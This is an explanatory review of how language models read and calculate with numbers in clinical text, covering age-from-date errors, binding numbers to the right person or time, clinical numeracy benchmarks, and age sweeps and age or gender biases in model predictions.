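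Long arithmetic and proofs make different demands on a model. A sum of two 50-digit numbers has one right answer, and an error in any column makes the answer wrong. A model that has to write just the answer has little opportunity to notice the error. A proof may contain hardly any long numbers. The model can write it over thousands of tokens, try several approaches and discard those that fail, and a person or a proof checker can test the result. GPT-5 got 14.2% of the hard multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with long reasoning.

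Bie and colleagues accept that tools or special training could probably solve addition, but they worry about similar weaknesses that are harder to spot. They also argue that making models larger is unlikely to remove the errors, since even the best model they tested failed as numbers grew. The carry errors support this argument for answers produced without tools, but they matter less for a system that sends every sum to a calculator.

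### From a date of birth to an age

Some records give a date of birth instead of an age. Take a patient born on 12 March 1952 and admitted on 6 February 2026. Subtracting the years gives 2026 − 1952 = 74, but the birthday is still 34 days away, so the patient is 73. The full rule is:

age = year of admission − year of birth − c

Here c is 1 if the patient has not yet had their birthday in the year of admission, and 0 otherwise. The rule combines a subtraction with a comparison of two dates. That comparison can go wrong in the same way as comparing lengths in different units, because the month counts before the day. On 20 February the patient would still be 73, although 20 is larger than 12.

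Several plausible shortcuts give the wrong age:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract the years | 74 |
| Count the days (26,994), divide by 365.25 and round | 73.9, rounded to 74 |
| Read an admission date of 06/02/2026 as 2 June | 74 |
| Subtract the years and check the birthday | 73 |

Dividing the patient's age in days by 365 and dropping the fraction gives the right age on 6 February. From 22 February until the birthday 18 days later, it gives an age one year too high, because the patient has lived through 18 leap days. Subtracting the birth year from the current year gives the wrong age for about half of all patients, averaged over the year, if birthdays are spread evenly. On 6 February it is wrong for nine in ten, because most birthdays are still to come.

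The two-path account of addition suggests why a direct answer might make the first of these errors. For 2026 − 1952, one path estimates a number in the seventies and the other computes the last digit, 6 − 2 = 4, so together they give 74. To reach 73, a third path has to compare the months and change the last digit. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and it assumes subtraction works like addition. The helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark carried over to subtraction, but *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that the two operations use largely distinct neurons.

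Models can calculate with dates in a single pass. The component for "6 + 9" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also becomes active in lists of scientific references. One reference cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. The model correctly predicts the publication year, 1959 + 36 = 1995, without writing out the sum. When researchers replaced the component with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This calculation uses only whole years, whereas calculating a person's age from their date of birth also requires checking whether their birthday has passed that year.

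Scores on general arithmetic benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a model calculates age from dates. Neither Number Cookbook's four formats nor the nine tasks of Kreitner and colleagues include calendar dates. Good results on these benchmarks show that a model can do the easy part of the calculation, subtracting 1952 from 2026.

Written steps turn the problem into three simple ones: 2026 − 1952 = 74, 6 February comes before the birthday on 12 March, and 74 − 1 = 73. A date function does the same without error if the model passes it the right dates in the right order. A fine-tuned classifier cannot write out steps or call a function, so if a note gives only the two dates, it has to work out the age inside its layers. A model given a zero-shot prompt that demands an answer word at once has to do the same.

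On the invented risk curve from earlier, an age of 74 instead of 73 raises the estimate from 9.3% to 10.0%. A one-year error matters more for a patient born on 12 March 1951 who is 74 on the day of admission. Subtracting the birth year from the admission year gives 75, which adds a point to the stroke score CHA₂DS₂-VASc.

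## Finding the right number in a patient record

Subtracting the wrong dates usually puts a patient's age out by one year. A model that picks the wrong number from the record can be out by decades. Take another invented note:

> 74-year-old man with cough and fever. Father died of a heart attack at 58, mother alive at 96. Smoked from 19 to 61. HR 92, was 81 on arrival. Sat 92% on room air.

Every numeral in it has two digits. To use one, a model has to attach it to a person, a variable, a unit and a time:

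| Numeral | Person | Variable | Unit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | patient | age | years | now |
| 58 | father | age at death | years | in the past |
| 96 | mother | age | years | now |
| 19, 61 | patient | ages when he started and stopped smoking | years | in the past |
| 92 | patient | heart rate | beats per minute | now |
| 81 | patient | heart rate | beats per minute | on arrival |
| 92 | patient | oxygen saturation | per cent | now |

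Researchers call this the binding problem. The note gives a unit for only two of the numerals, the 74 and the second 92. If a model took the father's 58 as the patient's age, the invented risk curve from earlier would give 2.9% instead of 10.0%, and the stroke score would no longer include the point for age. The error would be hard to spot because 58 is an ordinary age for a patient.

### How models keep facts together

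Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts about "a green square and a blue circle". They found that the larger Pythia and LLaMA models add a matching tag, called a binding ID, to the hidden states of an object and its colour. If a model treats the note the same way, "father" and "58" share one tag, and "man" and "74" share another.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models find the tagged item again. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model asked who loves pie can work out that pie is in the second clause and fetch the name from there, look for the name that occurs together with "pie", or follow a pointer straight to "Ann". To separate these methods, they copied the last token's hidden state from a run on one text into a run on another, choosing the texts so that each method would give a different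 answer.

In lists of 20 clauses, position controlled the answer at the start and the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many other answers came from nearby clauses. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A long row of vital signs (such as heart rate and blood pressure) has a similar structure, so a model might well return a neighbouring value instead of the correct one.

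Newer models are better at binding facts to the right person. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested sentences that force a model to store facts about two people on the same token. Even large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B regularly failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

### Earlier values of the same variable

Matching a number to its time is harder when a record repeats the variable. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a blood pressure of 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. The model has to report the last reading, 125. The paper's test used words instead of readings. It updated the values of 46 categories between 3 and 400 times each, in mixed order, and asked for the last value in each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and telling the models to ignore the earlier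 values barely helped.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports a similar test on 39 models that also asked for the first value. With 3 values per category, the models averaged 94% accuracy on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. When a model got the latest value wrong, it gave an earlier value from the right category in 56.1% of cases, no value in 42.5%, and an invented value in only 0.2%. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 4.5 handled both questions almost equally well.

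A patient's age changes only once a year, so a single note rarely contains conflicting ages. But a record that covers ten years contains about ten different ages, and clinicians often copy old text into new notes, which can carry over an outdated age.

### Vital signs in three formats

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models can handle the numbers in real patient records. Their benchmark, ClinicNumRobBench, takes series of vital signs from MIMIC-IV and presents the same readings as structured data, as sentences from a fixed template with full names and units, and in a note style. The note style uses wording from real patient notes, with abbreviations such as "HR", missing units and varied punctuation. The 42 question templates cover retrieval, arithmetic, comparison and aggregation, the four operations described earlier. Comparison questions include when a vital sign first exceeded a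 threshold and when it was highest.

The prompt told every model to think step by step, so these are not direct answers. Among the 17 entries, 16 scored above 85% on retrieval from structured data, and 13 did so in the note style. Comparison and aggregation were much weaker, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.4% and 15.9% on them with structured data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two OpenAI models:

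| Operation | GPT-5, structured | GPT-5, fixed sentences | GPT-5, note style | GPT-4.1-mini, structured | GPT-4.1-mini, fixed sentences | GPT-4.1-mini, note style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 96.3 |
| Arithmetic | 97.3 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| Comparison | 86.7 | 84.8 | 72.2 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 83.0 |
| Aggregation | 78.6 | 79.6 | 62.2 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 71.6 |

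Fixed sentences barely lowered the two models' scores, but the note style lowered them by 10 to 17 points on comparison and aggregation. Nguyen and colleagues found that turning on reasoning mode raised the score of a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 71.3% to 94.3% on comparison tasks using structured data.

### What the comparison scores measure

GPT-5 surprisingly did worse than GPT-4.1-mini on comparison, and the scoring may be part of the reason. The answer to every comparison question is a date and time, and the benchmark requires an exact match. A model that finds the right reading but gives the heart rate, or writes the date differently, gets no credit.

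Answers in the wrong form could explain the lowest scores. MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, got 71.3% of the arithmetic right and 1.6% of the comparisons. If a record had ten readings, picking a time at random would be right 10% of the time. A score so far below chance suggests that the model's answers had the wrong form, so it is weak evidence about whether the model could tell which reading was higher.

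Ties may be another problem. If a patient's heart rate peaked at 110 twice, both times are correct, and an answer key that lists only one would mark some right answers wrong. This could explain why, with structured data, GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B both scored 89.6% on questions about the highest value and 92.7% on questions about the lowest. They scored 97% to 100% on questions about when a reading first crossed a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that questions about the first drop below a threshold are the hardest for nearly all models, but GPT-4.1-mini got all of these right with structured data.

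The size of the benchmark is also unclear, because Nguyen and colleagues report 1,624 questions, but their counts for the four operations (240, 600, 383 and 201) add up to 1,424. Most of the models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 8B appears twice, with and without reasoning mode. The strongest model, GPT-5, dates from 2025. All the readings in a question belong to one patient, so the benchmark tests whether models attach a number to the right variable and time, but not whether they would confuse a patient's age with a parent's.

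### Abbreviations and missing units

Nguyen and colleagues tested which features of the note style caused the losses by starting from the fixed sentences and changing one thing at a time in the aggregation questions. Reordering the vital signs or changing the punctuation made little difference. Abbreviating the names and dropping the units did more harm, especially together. Gemma 3 4B fell from 43.8% to 30.8% and Phi-3.5-mini from 59.7% to 44.8%. The researchers' explanation is that the name and the unit in "heart rate 92 beats per minute" both help identify what the 92 measures, while an abbreviation alone is only a weak clue.

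For the better models, these two changes explain much less. GPT-4.1-mini fell by only 2.9 points when the sentences had neither full names nor units, but by 10.5 points in the full note style. Conversion errors could explain some of the remaining loss. Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 converted texts by hand and found that 96% were correct. If each reading has a 4% chance of being converted wrongly, 18% of questions that cover five readings would contain at least one error, although many errors would not change the answer.

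### Medical fine-tuning

Some developers train general models further on medical text. One would expect this to help with vital signs, but it often hurt. The table shows each score with structured data before and after the medical training, in per cent:

| Medical model (base model) | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediPhi (Phi-3.5-mini) | 98.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 22.0 | 53.3 → 29.5 | 55.2 → 15.9 |
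| MedGemma (Gemma 3 4B) | 100 → 97.5 | 79.2 → 71.3 | 63.4 → 1.6 | 41.8 → 15.9 |
| Meditron3 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 100 → 98.3 | 89.2 → 83.3 | 67.4 → 36.3 | 60.2 → 50.2 |
| Meditron3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 95.0 → 75.8 | 60.8 → 43.3 | 18.4 → 2.3 | 15.9 → 15.4 |
| UltraMedical (Llama 3.1 8B) | 95.0 → 89.6 | 60.8 → 66.7 | 18.4 → 27.2 | 15.9 → 31.3 |
| Huatuo-o1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 95.0 → 97.1 | 60.8 → 59.8 | 18.4 → 49.6 | 15.9 → 35.3 |

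UltraMedical and Huatuo-o1 improved on comparison and aggregation, probably because their developers had trained them on written reasoning. The other models' comparison losses may again come from answers in the wrong form, but that cannot explain MediPhi's 54-point fall in arithmetic, where the answer is a plain number. All six models are small, and the benchmark includes no large medical model for comparison.

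### Numbers in radiology reports

*Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* (Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test on real clinical text. The test used 300 reports each for CT scans of the lungs, bone density scans, ultrasound scans and PET scans (which measure how strongly tissue takes up a tracer). The model had to extract a number in three tasks and apply a rule in three others. Two of the rules depend on age.

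For osteoporosis, patients under 50 need a Z-score (bone density compared with people of the same age) of −2 or less, and patients of 50 or over need a T-score (compared with healthy young adults) of −2.5 or less. The common bile duct, which carries bile to the gut, counts as dilated above 6 mm up to the age of 60, and the limit rises by 0.1 mm for each later year. At 74 it is 6 + 14 × 0.1 = 7.4 mm. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

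| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | o1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the lowest T-score | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Extract the widest bile duct diameter | 86.0 | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Extract the largest lung nodule | 95.3 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 99.7 |
| Find tracer uptake above 5 | 62.0 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 99.7 |
| Identify osteoporosis | 79.3 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |
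| Identify a dilated bile duct | 96.0 | 96.7 | 98.7 | 99.0 |

The scores for the two age rules are misleadingly high because most patients did not have the condition. A model that always answered "no" would be right for 75.3% of the bone scans and 86.3% of the ultrasound reports. The typical bile duct measured 4 mm, well below the limit at any age, so few answers depended on the age adjustment.

Llama's most frequent error, made in 75 PET reports, was to assume uptake values that the report did not contain. The two OpenAI models, which reason before they answer, made no apparent mistakes in calculation or comparison. The remaining errors in the more advanced models mostly involved medical knowledge, such as mistaking another bile duct for the common bile duct, or an image series number for a measurement. Both examples are binding errors, in which the model copies a number correctly but attaches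 it to the wrong thing.

Nowroozi and colleagues also repeated the extraction tasks with an instruction to reply with the number alone. Llama's accuracy on the T-score fell from 98.7% to 37.3%, and the distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy on the bile duct fell from 96.3% to 74.7%. The OpenAI models stayed above 97%. Any extra text now counted as an error, so part of the drop came from replies that didn't follow the format. These format errors still matter for software that passes the reply to a risk formula.

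### From one report to a whole record

A patient record can be much longer than a radiology report. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) covers 68 patients with a median of 400 notes each. It has 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, and physicians checked the answers. Models left out facts far more often than they made them up. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 with the most recent notes in its input, found 78% of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of 50 responses, 99.2% of the stated facts agreed with the record.

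Models can also use numbers from the wrong period. In *ESL-Bench* (2026), a test with synthetic health records, GPT-5.2 had to average a patient's resting heart rate over the 14 days before an event and used the wrong period. The same kind of error was common among the other models that used tools.

Newer systems can also search patient data by running code. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six of them a terminal and 75 tasks with real patient data. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 50.7%. Many tasks involved scans or tissue slides, so these scores only loosely indicate how well the systems handle numbers. The systems still struggled to find every error that the researchers had planted in hospital data, such as an impossible reading, even though a database labels each value with its patient, variable and time.

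### Reading a number and using it

The benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much error comes from misreading values and how much arises later. With structured data, GPT-5 retrieved every individual value correctly but got 21.4% of the aggregation questions wrong, so those errors arose in comparing and counting, or in the scoring. With the note format, the error rate was 16.4 points higher. GPT-5 retrieved 98.8% of individual values in that format, so if a question involved six readings, it would read all six correctly about 93% of the time. Misreading alone would then lower its score from 78.6% to about 73%, but the actual score was 62.2%. On these assumptions, misread values account for about a third of the additional errors.

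Experiments on hidden states also show that a model can retain a number or fact it has read and still fail to use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 small open models eight pairs of words followed by random text, then asked for the partner of one word. When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe could still read the correct partner from the hidden state 32% of the time on average, against 12.5% for random guessing. Pushing the hidden state towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models they tried this on, by 16.8 percentage points on average.

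The position of information in a prompt also matters. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model began to answer but chose the wrong candidate from the text. In a long-distance test, repeating the correct pairing close to the question raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. The researchers supplied the correct pairing themselves. A hospital could do the same for age by copying it from the patient's file to the end of the prompt.

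A note usually states the patient's age once, in the first line, next to the words "year-old", and current models rarely miss it there. They are more likely to make mistakes when the note doesn't state the age and they have to calculate it. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, a language model received the patients' dates of birth and discharge and wrote 25 summaries in German. A third of them gave the wrong age. The researchers proposed calculating the age beforehand and adding it to the data.

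## How predicted risk changes when only the age changes

Even when a model finds the right age in a note, it may use it badly. Age sweeps can reveal this. The most thorough published sweeps cover three clinical classifiers from 2021, which ranked patients almost equally well but responded to age in very different ways.

### Sweeps of three clinical classifiers

Van Aken and colleagues tested how age affects the predictions of CORe, their version of BioBERT with the extra training stage on symptoms and outcomes. They took 20 random admission notes, changed the age by hand from 18 up to the label "Age over 90", and recorded the predicted risk of death in hospital. The risk rose with age in every note, as doctors would expect. The curves also had peaks with no medical reason, which the researchers traced to age groups in which more patients had died in the original data.

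In a larger test the same year, *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021) used 73 versions of each of the 9,829 notes in the test set, one for every age from 18 to 89 and one with the "over 90" label. This gave 717,517 predictions per model for each task, which the paper averaged at each age. Each average covers the same patients, so a difference between two ages can only come from changing the age in the note.

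The test compared CORe with BioBERT and PubMedBERT. All three have the same design and were trained on the same hospital notes, but their earlier training used different text. BioBERT began as a general BERT model, while PubMedBERT was trained on biomedical articles from the start.

| Model | AUROC for death | Average predicted risk of death | Response to the stated age |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.843 | 33% | Small rise above 60, steeper rise for "over 90" |
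| CORe | 0.840 | 24% | Strong, with many of the peaks and dips in the training data |
| BioBERT | 0.826 | 12% | None, except a rise for "over 90" |

The AUROC values differ by less than two points, so comparing them doesn't show that BioBERT hardly uses the patient's age. BioBERT can still rank patients well because the rest of the note contains much of the same information. For example, older patients tend to have longer lists of diagnoses and drugs. The models' average predicted risks differ widely. About 10.5% of the patients in the whole dataset died, so PubMedBERT, which has the best AUROC, overstates the risk about threefold.

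BioBERT's predicted risk probably rises at "over 90" because of the form of the label. The label covers all patients above 89 and is worded unlike any ordinary age, so a model could learn that it goes with a higher risk without learning the order of numbers. If BioBERT had used that order, we would expect its predicted risk to rise somewhat at 88 and 89 too.

Outside the research data, hospital notes say "92-year-old" rather than "Age over 90". The classifiers were not fine-tuned on any notes that give the patient's own age as 92. BioBERT would probably estimate no higher risk for a 92-year-old than for a 60-year-old with an otherwise identical note, although nobody has published that test.

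### A higher risk at 73 than at 74

Van Aken and colleagues also varied the age when predicting common diagnoses, and here the three models behaved similarly. The models' estimated risk of acute kidney failure rose with age and their estimated risk of drug abuse fell, both less sharply than the rates in the training data.

Some curves had peaks. For example, the models gave a higher risk of cardiac dysrhythmias (irregular heart rhythms) at 73 than at 74. Van Aken and colleagues show this in a graph but do not state the size of the gap. According to them, the models do not capture that 73 and 74 are consecutive, so the effect of age depends only on the separate age tokens in the training notes.

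This is plausible for models of the BERT family, which probably read each two-digit age as one token. If every age is a separate category, the model has to learn the risk at each age from patients of exactly that age. The MIMIC-III training set has 32,721 discharge summaries, an average of about 450 for each of the 73 age categories. Older ages are more common in intensive care, so 500 summaries per age is a reasonable round figure for patients in their seventies.

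Suppose that 10% of the patients die. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, for the difference between two neighbouring ages is then:

√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

On the invented risk curve from earlier, the true risk rises by only 0.8 points from 74 to 75. The real yearly rise among intensive-care patients may be smaller or larger, but chance differences would hide any rise of about this size. With a true rise of 0.8 points, the younger of two neighbouring ages would have the higher death rate in the notes about one time in three. Doubling the data to 1,000 notes per age would still leave the yearly rise with a standard error of 1.3 points. The dataset would need more than 11,000 notes for every age to make the rise twice its standard error.

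The noise is larger for more common outcomes. If 30% of patients had a dysrhythmia, the standard error would be 2.9 points. A dip in predicted risk from age 73 to 74 is therefore expected from a model that learned each age separately.

The same notes contain plenty of information about age for a model that pools neighbouring years. If it compared two groups that each span ten ages, it would have about 5,000 notes in each, and the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points. That is far smaller than the 11.6-point rise in the invented curve between 74 and 84. The jumps therefore appear when a model follows the yearly detail too closely, and they do not show that the dataset is too small to reveal the effect of age.

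### How a dip changes a decision

Suppose a hospital's software raises an alert when the predicted risk of death is at least 10%. The table uses the invented risk curve and invented counts of deaths among 500 training patients at each age. All the counts are within the range that chance would commonly produce.

| Age | True risk | Deaths among 500 | Risk copied from the notes | Alert from the true risk | Alert from the copied risk |
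|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 8.6% | 40 | 8.0% | no | no |
| 73 | 9.3% | 52 | 10.4% | no | yes |
| 74 | 10.0% | 45 | 9.0% | yes | no |
| 75 | 10.8% | 53 | 10.6% | yes | yes |
| 76 | 11.7% | 60 | 12.0% | yes | yes |

With the copied risks, a patient whose condition never changes would get an alert at 73, none at 74 and another at 75. The predicted risk drops by 1.4 points from 73 to 74, less than one standard error.

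Only patients whose risk is near the threshold are affected. A patient with a risk of 40% gets the alert at every age, and one with a risk of 2% never does. The real models also weakened the patterns in their training data, at least for diagnoses. If a model reproduced only half of each deviation in the table, its estimates would be about 9.8% at 73 and 9.5% at 74. Neither would raise an alert, so the alert would just come a year late.

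### Other explanations for a jump

The noise calculation shows that chance could produce the dip at 74, but it does not prove that the models failed to encode the order of ages. Wallace and colleagues recovered the approximate size of numbers below 100 from the embeddings of BERT, a closely related model. Those embeddings therefore contained information about order, which a classifier might not have used.

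Models that receive numbers as numeric inputs rather than text can have jagged curves too. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts survival in prostate cancer from recorded features of 68,345 patients. Survival should fall steadily as tumour stage or the level of PSA, a blood marker, rises, but the model's curves went up and down, even at values for which it had many patients. When its developers forced the curves to move in one direction, the AUROC stayed at 0.77. A flexible model can therefore produce jagged curves by fitting noise, even if it has no difficulty reading numerals, and removing the bumps need not reduce accuracy.

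The comparison of the three classifiers supports the same conclusion. BioBERT learned from the same notes as CORe, with the same chance differences between ages, but its mortality curve was flat. CORe may have followed the data more closely because its extra training stage included those 32,721 summaries, so it had seen many of the patients before fine-tuning. Van Aken and colleagues did not test this.

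Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could remove all notes about 74-year-olds from the fine-tuning data and then ask for a prediction at 74. A model that uses the order of ages should give a risk between those for 73 and 75, whereas a model that treats each age as a separate token could give almost any value. Researchers could also repeat the fine-tuning on a different random sample of patients and check whether the dip moves to another age, which would mean it came from the sample.

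A jump in predicted risk could also reflect a real difference between patients. One more year hardly changes the body, but doctors may treat people differently on either side of a round number. *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest* describes people's tendency to judge a number by its first digit, so that 79 and 80 seem further apart than 78 and 79. It cites work by Olenski and colleagues in which surgeons saw 80-year-olds as riskier than 79-year-olds for heart bypass operations after a heart attack.

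In *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, 50% of patients aged 79 received chemotherapy but only 45% of those aged 80. Rates of surgery and radiotherapy did not differ, and neither did adjusted survival, despite the gap in chemotherapy. Left-digit bias also depends on the setting. Shurtz (2022), in *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, found none among Israeli family doctors in ordinary visits. When the doctors saw unfamiliar patients who wanted immediate care, they ordered more basic tests for those just past a birthday ending in zero.

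A model trained on such records could correctly learn a jump at 80. The trade article *hidden risk from round numbers in clinical decisions* reports on research into these effects and recommends models that expose and correct them. These effects don't explain a higher predicted risk at 73 than at 74, since both ages begin with a 7 and neither is a usual medical cutoff. The best explanation for that pair is still that the models copied sampling noise, whether or not they also represent numerical order to some degree.

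### Notes that no longer fit the age

Editing only the age can produce an impossible patient. In the invented note about the man who smoked from 19 to 61, changing his age to 30 puts the end of his smoking 31 years in the future. More often the mismatch is subtle, such as a 25-year-old with a drug list typical of someone in their eighties. A model's prediction for such a note may be poor evidence of how it treats real 25-year-olds.

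The objection is serious at the ends of a sweep, where the stated age may not fit the rest of the note. A model might then rely more on the rest of the note, which could explain part of a flat curve. The objection is weak for neighbouring years, because a note about a 73-year-old is almost always still believable at 74, so a mismatch cannot explain the dip.

Van Aken and colleagues plotted the models' curves next to the actual rates at each age in the training data. Real patients of 80 differ from real patients of 30 in their illnesses as well as their age, whereas the edited notes differ only in age. A good model's curve from the edited notes should therefore be flatter than the curve in the data. A better comparison would be the effect of age in a conventional formula that also includes the patient's illnesses.

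### Larger language models

The classifiers in these sweeps are small by current standards. The *DeVisE* benchmark (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) tested eight larger models without fine-tuning, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1-mini and two medical models. The models predicted death in hospital and length of stay in intensive care from 1,001 admission notes in MIMIC-IV.

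For each patient they drew five ages at random from each of four bands (18–35, 36–55, 56–75 and 76–91), which gave 20,020 edited notes. They reported results only by band, and 73 and 74 are in the same band, so the published figures cannot show a jump between those two ages.

Age affected the predicted length of stay more than gender or ethnicity did, and older age bands generally had longer predicted stays. For several models, though, the 56–75 band did not differ significantly from the others. The age effect is a real feature of the models' behaviour, but their predictions were only slightly more accurate than guessing. The models had to choose among four equally common ranges of stay, and their average accuracy on the full notes was 29%, against 25% for guessing.

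DeVisE has more detail on vital signs. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues changed one reading at a time and checked whether the predicted risk moved in the expected direction, for example upwards when the heart rate went from 94 to 120. They tested both the full admission note and a short template with only age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. The table shows the results for predicted death, in per cent. "Changed answers" are cases in which the edit switched the model's more likely answer between survival and death.

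| Model | Full note, right direction | Full note, changed answers | Template, right direction | Template, changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 73.1 | 0.9 | 90.1 | 32.4 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 14B (medical) | 69.8 | 0.6 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 72.4 | 1.8 | 90.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.5 | 15.0 | 88.3 | 29.5 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 54.8 | 4.0 | 82.4 | 10.4 |
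| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.7 | 1.4 | 89.7 | 16.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 4.1 | 82.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62.9 | 7.1 | 88.3 | 33.3 |
| Average | 67.1 | 4.4 | 87.9 | 21.9 |

A model that moved its estimate at random would move it in the right direction about half the time, so 67% on full notes is a modest result. Four of the eight models changed their answer in fewer than 2% of cases. Some of this stability is reasonable, since a heart rate should count for less when the note also mentions advanced cancer. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of the vital signs. The templates show that most of the models can respond to these numbers in the right direction when the text contains little else.

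The benchmark's definition of the right direction is also rough. It counts a systolic (upper) blood pressure of 130 as "high" and therefore more severe than 110, although 130 is hardly alarming in intensive care. Blood pressure readings make up 44% of the edited vital signs, so some answers that the benchmark marks as wrong may be medically sensible. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the scale treats very low and very high readings as equally severe.

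They also measured how far each edit shifted the model's probabilities, using the KL divergence, a distance that is 0 when nothing changes. On full notes it rounded to 0.00 for three of the models. This measure is too coarse to show the effect of a one-year change in age. If a model raised its predicted risk from 10.0% to 10.8%, as the invented curve requires from age 74 to 75, the KL divergence would be about 0.0004 and would also round to 0.00. The results of an age sweep therefore have to include the change in risk itself.

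### Models from 2026

No one appears to have published a year-by-year age sweep of a leading 2026 model. Related studies change age in wide steps or compare different people. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) adds 5, 10 or 15 years to the recorded ages of COVID-19 patients in a model of patient timelines. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) uses small open models to simulate survey respondents and their answers about their chance of living to a given age. The simulated answers fell steadily with the respondent's age, as they do among real people, but each respondent had a different profile.

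The closest test of recent models uses three ages. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini the same complaint from patients aged 25, 38 and 65. The patient had suffered two weeks of constant headache, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Each model answered 30 times for each patient. The figures are the percentage of answers that sent the patient to an emergency room:

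| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3 | 96.7 | 66.7 |
| Man, 38 | 33.3 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Man, 65 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Woman, 25 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Woman, 38 | 0 | 100 | 73.3 |
| Woman, 65 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |

The percentages never fall with age, and nothing suggests that the models misread the numerals. Wong attributes the pattern to each model's diagnosis. Gemini diagnosed idiopathic intracranial hypertension in every woman aged 25 or 38 and in none aged 65. This condition, a rise in pressure around the brain with no visible cause, mostly affects women of childbearing age, and doctors often manage it outside hospital. The models' answers apparently reflected this and rated the case as less urgent. Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause, because the condition can blind patients, but did not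 compare the answers with those of doctors.

Diagnosis alone cannot explain why Claude sent more of the older women to the emergency room. Claude named the same condition for all the 25-year-old women and 87% of the 38-year-olds, but sent 7% of the younger group and 100% of the older group to the emergency room. Age must also have affected the decision in some other way. Three ages are too few to show whether the rise is gradual or happens almost entirely at one birthday, such as the 30th.

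### Number errors and age stereotypes

Wong's results show why a strong reaction to age isn't necessarily an error in handling numbers. A model can interpret "25" correctly and still apply a generalization about young women that is wrong for the patient or the decision. This is an age stereotype in a broad sense, because the prediction relies on what is typical of a group when it should depend on the details of the case. Since age is a real risk factor, it is often hard to distinguish a stereotype from sound medical knowledge.

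*Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* reports a possible case. In 8 of 30 responses about patients over 65, the models recommended less aggressive treatment than for younger patients with identical symptoms. The sample is small, and milder treatment is sometimes right for an older person.

Age can also influence a model's advice when no number in the text changes. Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, turned 170 written cases into speech with different voices and asked six models that accept audio whether the patient needed surgery. When the models answered directly, four of the six gave significantly different advice for young and old voices. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery for 85.3% of the cases in a young voice and 73.5% in an old one. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the average gap shrank from 4.9 to 3.7 points, but it was significant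 in five models. Part of the gap may come from poorer audio, since a speech recogniser got 8.9% of the words wrong in the old voices and 6.1% in the young ones.

In the test by van Aken and colleagues, describing a patient as transgender lowered the predicted risk of death in all three classifiers. Van Aken and colleagues think this is probably because the training data included only seven transgender patients, most of them fairly young. If so, the word "transgender" lowered the predicted risk as a low age would, even though it doesn't indicate age, and this could harm older transgender patients.

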